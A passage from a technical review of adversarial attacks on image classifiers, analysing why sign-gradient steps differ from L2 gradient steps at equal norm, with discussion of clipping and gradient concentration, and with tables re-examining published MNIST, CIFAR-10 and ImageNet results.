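The alignment can jump when derivatives change from zero to tiny nonzero values. Suppose again that 100 pixels have equal derivatives. If the other 684 derivatives are exactly zero, the sign step and the L2 gradient step are identical and the alignment is 1. If each of the 684 is instead a billionth the size of the others, the alignment is 0.36. The gradient barely changes, but the L2 norm of a sign step with a fixed $\varepsilon$ grows from $10\varepsilon$ to $28\varepsilon$.

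The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel may not be exactly zero, even if the pixel never varies in the training data. Some border pixels are black, with value 0, in every MNIST training picture. In a fully connected network, the training gradient for a first-layer weight includes the pixel's value as a factor, so it is zero for the weights attached to those pixels. These weights keep their random starting values unless some other part of the training shrinks them. The derivative for such a pixel is then usually not zero, and the sign step changes the pixel by the full amount.

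Mehouachi and Jabari prove that adding uniform random noise to a gradient will probably raise its alignment with its own signs if the noise is strong enough to swamp many of the small derivatives. The noise raises alignment by evening out the derivatives' sizes, but it also makes many of their signs random. High alignment in a noisy gradient therefore does not show that the sign step follows the true gradient closely.

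### Clipping on black backgrounds

Clipping to the valid pixel range can also shorten a sign step. A black pixel can only become brighter, so if its derivative is negative, clipping cancels that pixel's change.

Suppose 600 of the 784 pixels are black and half of those have negative derivatives. If all the other pixels have room to move, the sign step changes 484 pixels, and its L2 norm is $22\varepsilon$ instead of $28\varepsilon$. A step with a nominal norm of 1.5 then has an actual norm of 1.18.

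Clipping can shorten both steps, usually by different amounts, so an experimenter who sets $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{d}$ and clips afterwards is not comparing them at equal norm. The fraction of its gain that the sign step loses is the share of $\|g\|_1$ from the pixels that clipping blocks, while for the gradient step it is their share of $\|g\|_2^2$. If the blocked pixels have small derivatives, their share of $\|g\|_2^2$ is smaller than their share of $\|g\|_1$, so the gradient step loses a smaller fraction of its gain.

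*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) shows how to restore the intended norm after clipping. The clipped step's squared norm is a piecewise linear function of the squared scale factor, with a bend wherever another pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the bends gives the exact scale factor without trial and error. Dividing by the shortened norm does not work, because a larger step can push more pixels to their limits.

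In the example with 600 black pixels, restoring the norm to 1.5 after clipping raises the change to each movable pixel from 0.054 to 0.068. If all 100 important pixels are movable, the sign step now gains 45% as much as the L2 gradient step, up from 36%, because clipping removed changes only from unimportant pixels and rescaling enlarged the changes to the important ones.

The same rescaling, applied to the gradient, gives the best L2 step that stays within the pixel range. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use a general solution for Lp budgets from earlier work by Boreiko and colleagues. For an L2 budget it takes the form

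$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \, \min\left(r_i,\; t\,|g_i|\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the distance that pixel $i$ can move in the direction of its sign before reaching 0 or 1. The attacker chooses $t$ so that the whole step has an L2 norm of $c$. Pixels with too little room stop at their limits, and the others move further in proportion to their derivatives.

Clipping can also mislead anyone who judges an attack by looking at its perturbation. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) points out that a pixel already at 1 can only get darker, so the clipped perturbation shows traces of the original image. In its example, a clipped perturbation of a lemon resembles the lemon more than the unclipped version does, because of the pixel limits rather than the network.

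### How concentrated real gradients are

The Gaussian and Laplace values are reference points, and a trained network's gradients may be distributed quite differently. Researchers have measured gradient concentration in several ways, and most of these measures can be converted directly into alignment.

Mehouachi and Jabari borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it describes how many sites an electron effectively occupies. Their version for gradients is

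$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 = d\,A^2.$$

Multiplying the squared alignment, $A^2$, by $d$ gives an effective number of pixels, between 1 and $d$. This number is 100 for the picture with 100 equal derivatives and 684 negligible ones, and about 499 for Gaussian entries on 784 pixels. Duhme and colleagues use the Hoyer measure, $S$, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. The alignment is $A = 1 - S(1 - 1/\sqrt{d})$, which is close to $1 - S$ for large pictures.

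On MNIST there are signs of strong concentration. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, report that most derivatives lie between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. They scaled each gradient so that its largest entry became a chosen whole number, 100 or 200 in their main tests, and rounded the rest. On an adversarially trained network, most entries would have rounded to zero without a forced minimum size of 1. These results do not determine the alignment, which also depends on how many large entries there are, but they do show that the sign step gives a great many very small derivatives the same weight as the largest.

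Mehouachi and Jabari tracked the participation ratio while training networks on single-step attacks. Training on sign steps can end in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the sign step but fails against multi-step attacks. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained on sign steps at 8/255 classified 84.89% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The participation ratio dropped sharply when the overfitting began, so the angle between the gradient and its signs widened then too.

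They conclude that concentrated gradients combined with L-infinity steps cause the collapse. In support, they trained networks with a method that lowers $p$ when the gradient becomes concentrated, which moves the training step closer to the gradient. These networks kept 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack. The result is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, because a fixed low $p$ also prevented the collapse, even though it does not respond to concentration. The participation ratio also rose moderately before it fell, and they say this pattern needs more experiments.

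Adversarial training can itself concentrate the gradient, because the L1 penalty that comes with small L-infinity perturbations favours gradients with low alignment.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for two-layer networks with two classes in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They let the number of training examples and the width of the network grow while the attack budget shrinks. In the limit, training produces a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, minimises a combination of the average L1 norm of its gradient and a measure of its complexity. The proof covers an objective that is close to adversarial training but matches it exactly only for certain losses. In experiments, they also found that adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the input gradients and made the gradients sparser.

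*Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes the same tendency in attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. L-infinity training made these maps more unequal than ordinary training did, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Attribution maps are not always plain gradients, so this evidence is indirect. Together, the theory and the measurements suggest that at equal L2 norm the sign step loses more on networks trained against L-infinity attacks than on ordinary networks.

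*signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studied a training method that updates a network's weights using only the signs of their gradients. It defines the density of a gradient as $\|g\|_1^2 / (d\|g\|_2^2)$, which is the square of the alignment. The weight gradients of a CIFAR-10 network were dense throughout training, which helps to explain why the method trains networks about as fast as ordinary gradient descent. But an attacker uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels of one picture, which can be much more concentrated than weight gradients averaged over the training set.

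### How much concentration an attack needs

If gradients are concentrated, a good L2 attack should concentrate its changes too, but only up to a point. Experiments by Shirian and colleagues with capped L1 attacks help show how much concentration is needed. Concentrating changes helps more under an L1 budget than under an L2 budget, yet on undefended networks these attacks kept most of their success when the change to each value was capped at 32/255 or less.

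The capped attacks succeeded by spreading the change over more pixels. Shirian and colleagues applied the same participation ratio to the perturbation instead of the gradient, and found that its median nearly tripled under the caps. To check whether the capped attacks were just making smaller changes overall, the researchers reran the uncapped attacks at the L1 norms the capped attacks had used. On an ImageNet network, one attack then changed an effective 215 values without a cap and 1,770 with a cap of 4/255.

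At equal L1 norm, a perturbation with a larger participation ratio has a smaller L2 norm. The eightfold increase on the ImageNet network cuts the L2 norm by about 65%. The original L1 attacks were therefore more concentrated than necessary, and an attacker with an L2 budget would do better to spread the change somewhat.

The capped perturbations were still far more concentrated than a sign step, so they don't show that the sign step is efficient. The 1,770 values are just over 1% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet picture. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues used an L1 budget of 4, which would change each value by about 0.33/255 if spread evenly over all 3,072. That is one-sixth of the tightest cap they tried. They showed that an attack can work without very large changes to a few pixels, but they did not test changing every pixel equally.

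An attack can also succeed more often if it enforces the cap at every step instead of only at the end. Shirian and colleagues ran an ordinary L1 attack on CIFAR-10 and then cut its large changes down to 16/255, which gave a success rate of 46.72%. Enforcing the same cap at every step gave about 92%, because the attack could move the excess to other pixels. For another attack, the difference between the two methods was 88 percentage points.

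Networks trained against L-infinity attacks behaved differently. On two of them, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the strongest L1 attack in the comparison lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. One would expect this if L-infinity training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, but the evidence is mixed. A second attack kept at least 95% of its success on the same networks with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, although on the ImageNet network it succeeded on only 6% of pictures even without a cap.

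### From first-order gain to accuracy

Alignment predicts the rise in loss only close to the original picture. Over a longer step, the part of the sign step perpendicular to the gradient can also raise or lower the loss. For the picture with 100 important pixels, a sign step of norm 1.5 has a perpendicular part of length 1.40, which may change the loss considerably even though its first-order gain is zero.

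A high alignment also does not show that the gradient is a good guide. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) tests this with a different cosine, the one between the sign step and the perturbation found by a ten-step PGD attack. A low value suggests that the gradient points toward higher loss only very close to the image, so a single step can fail even though there are high-loss points within the budget. This can happen even when the gradient's entries all have the same size, which gives a perfect alignment of 1.

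Even where the linear approximation is exact, a difference in gain need not produce a difference in accuracy. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient lies along the same line for every picture, so the alignment $A$ is also the same. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a sign step of norm $c$ changes exactly the same labels as an L2 gradient step of norm $Ac$. With an alignment of 0.80, accuracy under a sign step of norm 1.5 equals accuracy under a gradient step of norm 1.2.

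The two steps therefore differ only on pictures whose distance from the decision boundary is between 1.2 and 1.5. With the same alignment and the same 20% difference in gain, the accuracies will be nearly equal if few pictures lie in that range, but can differ greatly if many do. With more than two classes, the relevant gradient is the gradient of the score difference between the true class and a rival, and its alignment can differ from the loss gradient's.

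## Accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 at equal L2 norm

In 2015 Huang and colleagues compared the sign step and the L2 gradient step at equal L2 norm, on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On every network they attacked, the sign step left more pictures correctly classified, by about 2 to 29 percentage points.

### How they set up the test

For MNIST, Huang and colleagues divided pixel values by 256, which puts them between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, they subtracted 117 from every value, divided by 256, and cropped each image at random to 28 by 28 pixels. A change of 1 therefore equals 256 grey levels on both datasets. They trained on 50,000 images from each dataset and tested on 10,000.

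The simpler of the two digit networks has two hidden layers of 100 units, with each unit connected to every unit in the layer before. The other is LeNet, a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. The CIFAR-10 network is larger, with six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

They attacked each network with the sign step, the L2 gradient step and the nearest-class step, which aims at the closest rival class. They scaled all three to an L2 norm of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On an MNIST digit, a sign step of norm 1.5 changes each value by about 0.054, or 14 grey levels. A cropped CIFAR-10 image has 2,352 values, so a sign step of norm 0.5 changes each by $0.5/\sqrt{2352} \approx 0.010$, less than 3 grey levels.

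These changes are small for L-infinity attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues used a sign step of 0.25 on MNIST, which is nearly five times as large, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is three times as large.

### Undefended networks

The table gives accuracy in percent, from the later of the paper's two versions. Dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a steady mean and spread. The last column is the accuracy lost to the sign step divided by the accuracy lost to the L2 gradient step.

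| Network | No attack | Sign step | L2 gradient step | Nearest-class step | Relative damage of sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer | 97.7 | 28.7 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, two-layer, dropout | 98.2 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 19.3 | 0.82 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.1 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 0.39 |
| MNIST, LeNet, dropout | 99.2 | 76.9 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 0.79 |
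| CIFAR-10, dropout | 88.1 | 57.1 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 88.7 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 89.5 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 0.84 |

The gap is widest on LeNet, where the sign step causes errors on 19% of the digits and the L2 gradient step on 48%. Huang and colleagues show one of these digits, an 8 that LeNet still classifies correctly after the sign step but classifies as a 3 after either of the other two attacks.

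On LeNet, the nearest-class step was slightly stronger than the L2 gradient step across norms from 0 to 4, and both were much stronger than the sign step. A curve like this is better evidence than accuracy at one norm, which might happen to favour one attack. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) recommends reporting how steeply accuracy falls as the attack grows, for much the same reason.

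Both steps make the two-layer network misclassify most of the digits, and accuracy differs by only 8.6 points between them. The nearest-class step lowers accuracy far more than either, so the loss gradient evidently points in a noticeably different direction from the shortest path to a wrong answer.

Batch normalisation shrinks the gap between the two attacks on CIFAR-10 from 9.0 points to 1.8, mostly because both do much less harm to the normalised network. The sign step lowers its accuracy by 12.2 points and the L2 gradient step by 14.0, compared with 34.0 and 43.0 without normalisation. The ratio of the sign step's accuracy drop to the L2 step's rises only modestly, from 0.79 to 0.87. Huang and colleagues give no reason for the change.

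### Adversarially trained networks

Huang and colleagues compared attacks in order to find a better way to train networks. They tried the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which trains on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by sign steps. They also tried their own method, which trains only on images perturbed by L2 gradient steps, and experimented with perturbing the values after the network's first layers instead of the pixels.

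| Network and training | No attack | Sign step | L2 gradient step | Nearest-class step | Relative damage of sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer, sign steps | 99.1 | 93.9 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, two-layer, L2 gradient steps | 99.0 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, two-layer, internal perturbations | 98.6 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, LeNet, sign steps | 99.4 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 0.21 |
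| MNIST, LeNet, L2 gradient steps | 99.3 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, sign steps | 85.6 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 gradient steps | 86.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation, sign steps | 88.6 | 82.1 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation, L2 gradient steps | 89.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation, internal perturbations | 83.2 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 0.86 |

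The networks trained on L2 gradient steps did better than those trained on sign steps against all three attacks, even the sign step, although on CIFAR-10 the margin was often a point or less. Among the two-layer networks, both of those trained on perturbed pixels had 500 units per hidden layer and the ordinary one had 100, so some of the improvement over the ordinary network may come from the extra units. The comparison between attacks doesn't have this problem, because each row uses a single network.

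Adversarial training makes the sign step weaker, both overall and relative to the L2 gradient step. Its relative damage falls from 0.89 to 0.35 or 0.37 on the two-layer network, and from 0.79 to 0.56 or 0.59 on CIFAR-10. If adversarial training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, as the evidence for L-infinity training suggests, the sign step should weaken more than the L2 step. But the fall is almost as large on networks trained with L2 gradient steps, which have no tendency to favour L-infinity perturbations.

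A simpler explanation is that only a few pictures now lie within reach of either attack. Suppose the number of pictures within a distance $r$ of the decision boundary grows as $r^3$. With an alignment of 0.8, a sign step then succeeds on about half as many pictures as a gradient step of the same norm ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The sign step can therefore do little damage relative to the gradient step even with an ordinary alignment, and we can't use the tables to distinguish the two explanations.

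Training on internal perturbations worked less well. Huang and colleagues found that a small change to the pixels caused a much larger change in the network's internal values, so attacks disturbed those values more than the network could easily learn to resist.

### Two versions with different numbers

The first version of Huang and colleagues' paper, from November 2015, reports different accuracies for nominally the same experiments. LeNet kept 69.4% accuracy under the sign step and 40.0% under the L2 gradient step, compared with 80.8% and 51.9% in the later version. The two-layer network kept 18.7% and 8.5%, each at least ten points lower than in the later version.

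Accuracy without an attack also differs slightly between the versions, which suggests that the networks were retrained. Neither version reports how much accuracy varies across repeated training runs. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is at most half a percentage point, so the choice of test images cannot explain changes of ten points or more.

The differences between attacks are more informative than the accuracies themselves. Here they are in percentage points for the three undefended networks without dropout or batch normalisation:

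| Network | Sign step minus L2 gradient step, first version | Same, later version | L2 gradient step minus nearest-class step, first version | Same, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer | 10.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 12.7 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 29.4 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 |

The sign step's disadvantage is about the same in both versions, even where the accuracies changed by ten points. The nearest-class step's advantage varies much more. In the first version it is large on CIFAR-10 and small on the two-layer network, and in the later version the reverse is true. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the first version, the nearest-class step is weaker than the L2 gradient step. One of these networks keeps 52.0% accuracy under the nearest-class step and 49.2% under the L2 gradient step.

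That network had been trained on L2 gradient steps, and its later counterpart had 76.0% accuracy under the L2 gradient step. The later version added dropout in training, which may account for part of the 27-point increase. Not everything was rerun, since the row for the two-layer network trained on internal perturbations is identical in both versions.

The results within each version are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues attacked each network separately, and also tested all the networks on one fixed set of images, made by applying the L2 gradient step to the ordinary network. The ordinary network should therefore score the same on the fixed set as under its own L2 gradient attack. In the later version, it scores 36.1% on the fixed set but 20.1% under its own attack with the two-layer architecture, 74.6% but 51.9% with LeNet, and 76.9% but 42.0% on CIFAR-10. They may have used a separately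 trained copy to make the fixed set, but they don't say so.

The ranking of the sign step and the L2 gradient step seems much more reliable than the exact accuracies, since it holds for every network in both versions.

### Alignment and clipping

Huang and colleagues did not measure the alignment between the gradients and their signs. Their results are as expected if the sign step uses part of its L2 budget on unimportant pixels, but that explanation is an inference.

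They also don't say whether they clipped the perturbed pixels to the valid range. If they didn't, the MNIST comparison was at equal norm, but many black background pixels became negative, which is impossible in a real image. If they clipped after scaling, the images were valid but the norms were no longer equal.

Figures from *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) suggest how much clipping could matter. Its successful sign steps on MNIST, run with a widely used software package, had an average L-infinity norm of 0.296 and an average L2 norm of 6.09. If every pixel had changed by 0.296, the L2 norm would have been 8.3. An L2 norm of 6.09 corresponds to a change of 0.296 in only about 420 of the 784 pixels, which is what clipping on a mostly black background would produce.

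Clipping in the same proportion would cut a sign step of nominal norm 1.5 to about 1.1. It would usually shorten the L2 gradient step by a different amount, so part of the gap on MNIST could come from unequal norms. This matters less on CIFAR-10, where the sign steps of Chen and colleagues were only about 9% shorter than if every value had changed.

### How large a perturbation each attack needs

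Attacks can also be compared by the norm they need to cause an error, rather than by accuracy at a fixed norm. Chen and colleagues did this for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. For each image, they tried a grid of budgets and recorded the smallest that worked. They tested each kind of attack with a single step and with ten smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. The table gives the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets.

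| Dataset | One sign step | One L2 gradient step | Ten sign steps | Ten L2 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.09 (42.5%) | 3.28 (34.6%) | 3.47 (100%) | 2.41 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.37 (52.3%) | 1.16 (42.8%) | 0.68 (100%) | 0.49 (100%) |
| ImageNet | 7.10 (3%) | 6.82 (1%) | 2.08 (100%) | 2.36 (100%) |

With a single step, the sign attack needed about twice the average L2 norm of the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and the sign attack succeeded on more of them, so the comparison overstates its disadvantage if the extra images were harder. With ten steps, every attack succeeded on all the images, so the averages cover the same set, and the sign attack still needed about 40% more L2 norm on both datasets.

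On ImageNet the ten-step result is reversed, with the sign attack needing 12% less perturbation. Its average L-infinity norm was 0.01. Images for this network have 299 by 299 pixels, so changing every value by that much would give an L2 norm of about 5. The actual L2 norm was 2.08, so most values changed by less, probably because the signs of many derivatives flipped between steps and successive changes cancelled. After ten steps the perturbation no longer had the same size at every value, so the argument about a single sign step no longer applied.

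*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* tested a compromise between the sign step and the L2 step. It multiplied the normalised gradient by 100, then limited each pixel's change to $\varepsilon$. Pixels with large derivatives changed by the full $\varepsilon$, as in a sign step, while pixels with very small derivatives changed less. On one handwritten-digit classifier, this produced an error rate of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for the sign step, with about 12% less L2 distortion.

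In the best-known comparison of perturbation sizes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations from their DeepFool attack and from the sign step. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the ratios over the test set.

| Network | DeepFool | Sign step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5 |
| MNIST, two-layer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
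| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |

These ratios strongly favor DeepFool over the sign step, but they don't compare the two attacks on equal terms. DeepFool fits each perturbation to its picture, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single $\varepsilon$ per network for the sign step, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the pictures. Most pictures therefore received a larger perturbation than was needed to fool the network.

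That choice alone can produce a sizeable ratio. If the pictures' distances from the boundary were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the single budget large enough for 90% of them would be 1.8 times the average distance, even if both attacks moved in the same direction. An alignment of 0.8 would raise the ratio by a factor of 1.25, to 2.25. DeepFool's repeated steps and its choice of the nearest class presumably account for much of the rest. A fairer test of direction would have given the L2 gradient step a single budget chosen by the same 90% rule, but the paper does not include one.

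They also found that on some datasets the sign step could not make a network misclassify every picture, however large they made $\varepsilon$. The gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to the loss far from that picture.

### Five ImageNet networks

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares the two steps at almost equal L2 norm on 100 ImageNet pictures that all five of its networks classified correctly. The paper mainly studies whether pictures made to fool one network also fool another, but its tables include each network's accuracy on the pictures made to fool it.

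They measured perturbation size by the root mean square deviation, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 23.1 for the sign step and between 23.5 and 23.7 for the L2 gradient step, so the gradient step's norm was at most 3% larger. They calculated these values after clipping the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, so the match accounts for clipping, which might make the norms unequal on MNIST.

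The attacks used the loss $\log(1 - p_y)$ instead of the cross-entropy. Both losses depend only on the true class's probability and rise as it falls, so their gradients point in the same direction and the change of loss doesn't alter either attack.

The table gives the percentage of pictures still classified correctly. "Top five" counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. The last column gives results for random Gaussian noise with an average deviation of 23.6.

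| Network | Sign step | L2 gradient step | Sign step, top five | L2 gradient step, top five | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 23 | 83 |
| ResNet-101 | 13 | 4 | 33 | 20 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 5 | 29 | 18 | 78 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 74 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 67 |

The sign step is weaker on the three ResNets, which share a design and differ mainly in depth. It is slightly stronger on VGG-16 and slightly weaker on GoogLeNet, but each network was tested on 100 pictures, so a difference of one percentage point is a single picture. Across all five networks, the sign step failed in 37 of 500 attacks and the L2 gradient step failed in 15 of 500.

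The budget here is very large. A deviation of 23 on a 224 by 224 pixel picture is an L2 norm of about 35, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues also ran a 100-step attack, which fooled every network on all 100 pictures with a deviation between 1.2 and 1.6, at most about a fifteenth of the size. The single-step attacks still failed on some pictures despite the larger budget, so at this distance the failures depend on how the loss curves as well as on alignment.

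### The same norms under stronger attacks

The ImageNet test from 2016 is the latest known white-box accuracy comparison of this kind, and none is known for modern networks. Researchers now have little reason to run one, because they measure robustness with attacks that take many steps. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the single-step method, in its L2 and L-infinity forms, as its example of a weak attack, but notes that it remains highly effective against networks without robust training.

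Later work shows what stronger attacks achieve at the norms Huang and colleagues used. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) repeat the L2 gradient step and adjust the perturbation's norm as they go. They shrink the norm by 5% if the network misclassifies the current picture and enlarge it by 5% if not. They ran this attack, DeepFool and a slower optimisation attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture.

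An undefended convolutional network for MNIST kept 40.8% accuracy at an L2 norm of 1.5. LeNet, a different network, kept slightly more, 51.9%, under a single L2 gradient step. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network kept only 0.1% at a norm of 0.5, while the networks of Huang and colleagues kept 42.0% without batch normalisation and 74.7% with it. The normalised network's high accuracy under both single steps is therefore weak evidence that it was robust.

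To be misclassified, the median picture in these tests needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.39 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. If LeNet's distances were similar, a norm of 1.5 was close to the typical distance from the boundary, so a somewhat less efficient step would leave many pictures correctly classified. This would help explain the 29-point gap. On CIFAR-10 the budget was about four times the median, so a better attack could have changed many of the pictures that both single steps left correctly classified.

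The results for adversarially trained networks need the same caution. LeNet kept 96.3% accuracy under the L2 gradient step after training on such steps. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own multi-step attack, and it kept 87.2% at the same norm against the strongest of three attacks on each picture. A network released by Mądry's group kept 67.3%. On CIFAR-10 at a norm of 0.5, the figures were 67.6% for Rony and colleagues' network and 56.1% for the one from Mądry's group. These tests show how far single steps overestimate robustness, but they did not include a sign step, so they don't measure its disadvantage on such networks.

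## Comparisons in which the budgets do not match

Some published results strongly reverse the ranking found at equal L2 norm. In these comparisons the two steps differ in size as well as direction, and the effect of size can easily outweigh that of direction.

### One constant for both steps

Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient on the Performance of CNN*, compared the sign step $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$ with the unnormalised gradient step $\varepsilon \cdot g$ at the same constant $\varepsilon$. They attacked AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, and ResNet-18, a deeper one. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of their datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

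| Network and dataset | No attack | Sign step, 0.10 | Unnormalised gradient step, 0.10 | Sign step, 0.30 | Unnormalised gradient step, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.2 | 49.3 | 96.5 | 7.3 | 95.2 |
| AlexNet, Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 | 11.3 | 78.7 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 26.4 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.4 | 72.2 | 95.9 | 6.0 | 73.7 |
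| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 93.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On AlexNet the sign step looks far stronger, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in their matched test, but the AlexNet comparison gives the two steps equal constants, not equal norms. Before clipping, a sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.30$ has an L-infinity norm of 0.30 on every image and an L2 norm of 8.4 on an MNIST digit. The unnormalised gradient step has an L-infinity norm of $0.30 \times \max_i |g_i|$ and an L2 norm of $0.30 \times \|g\|_2$. The L-infinity norms match only if the largest absolute derivative is exactly 1, and the L2 norms on MNIST match only if $\|g\|_2$ is 28. If every derivative is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the gradient step changes every pixel by less than the sign step does,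 so it is the smaller perturbation in any Lp norm.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report the size of the gradients or perturbations, so readers cannot correct their figures.

The unnormalised step also depends on the units of the pixel values. If an experimenter stores them from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each derivative becomes 255 times smaller, and each unit covers 255 times less of the pixel range. Multiplying the gradient by the same constant therefore produces a step $255^2$, or about 65,000, times smaller relative to that range. With a sign step, the experimenter only has to express $\varepsilon$ in the new units.

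### Why confident classifiers have short gradients

The length of the unnormalised step varies between pictures because the cross-entropy gradient depends on how confident the classifier is. The gradient is a sum of the directions towards the rival classes, $\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$, weighted by their probabilities $p_k$. These weights add up to $1 - p_y$, the probability the classifier gives to all the wrong classes together. The length of the gradient therefore satisfies

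$$\|g\|_2 \le (1 - p_y) \, \max_{k \ne y} \|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, the bound shrinks towards zero unless the scores become correspondingly steeper. If the scores are equally steep and the other classes share the remaining probability in the same proportions, the gradient for a picture with $p_y = 0.9999$ is one thousandth as long as for one with $p_y = 0.9$. The unnormalised step is therefore shortest on the pictures classified with the most confidence, which are often the ones that need the largest change.

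A linear classifier with two classes shows how severe this is. As before, $m$ is the true class's lead in score and $h$ is the gradient of the rival's score minus the true class's. Then $1 - p_y = 1/(1 + e^m)$ and $g = h/(1 + e^m)$. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, each step closes the lead when

$$\varepsilon \|h\|_1 \ge m \ \text{ (sign step)}, \qquad \varepsilon \|h\|_2^2 \ge m(1 + e^m) \ \text{ (unnormalised gradient step)}.$$

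The sign step needs ten times the constant to overcome ten times the lead. For the unnormalised step, the right-hand side is about 3.7 for a lead of 1, 63 for a lead of 3 and 220,000 for a lead of 10. Multiplying the constant by six increases the lead this step can overcome by less than $\log 6 \approx 1.8$.

AlexNet's results on MNIST fit this pattern. Raising the constant from 0.05 to 0.30 cuts accuracy from 84.6% to 7.3% under the sign step, but only from 97.0% to 95.2% under the unnormalised step.

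In a second, more telling experiment in the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues took the pictures that each network misclassified and moved them down the gradient to see whether the network would then get them right. This needs the true label, so it could not serve as a defence in practice. On AlexNet with MNIST and a constant of 0.10, the reversed sign step corrected about 85% of the errors and the reversed unnormalised step about 86%. In the attack direction, with the same constant, the sign step had cut the number of correct answers by about 50% and the unnormalised step by only 2%.

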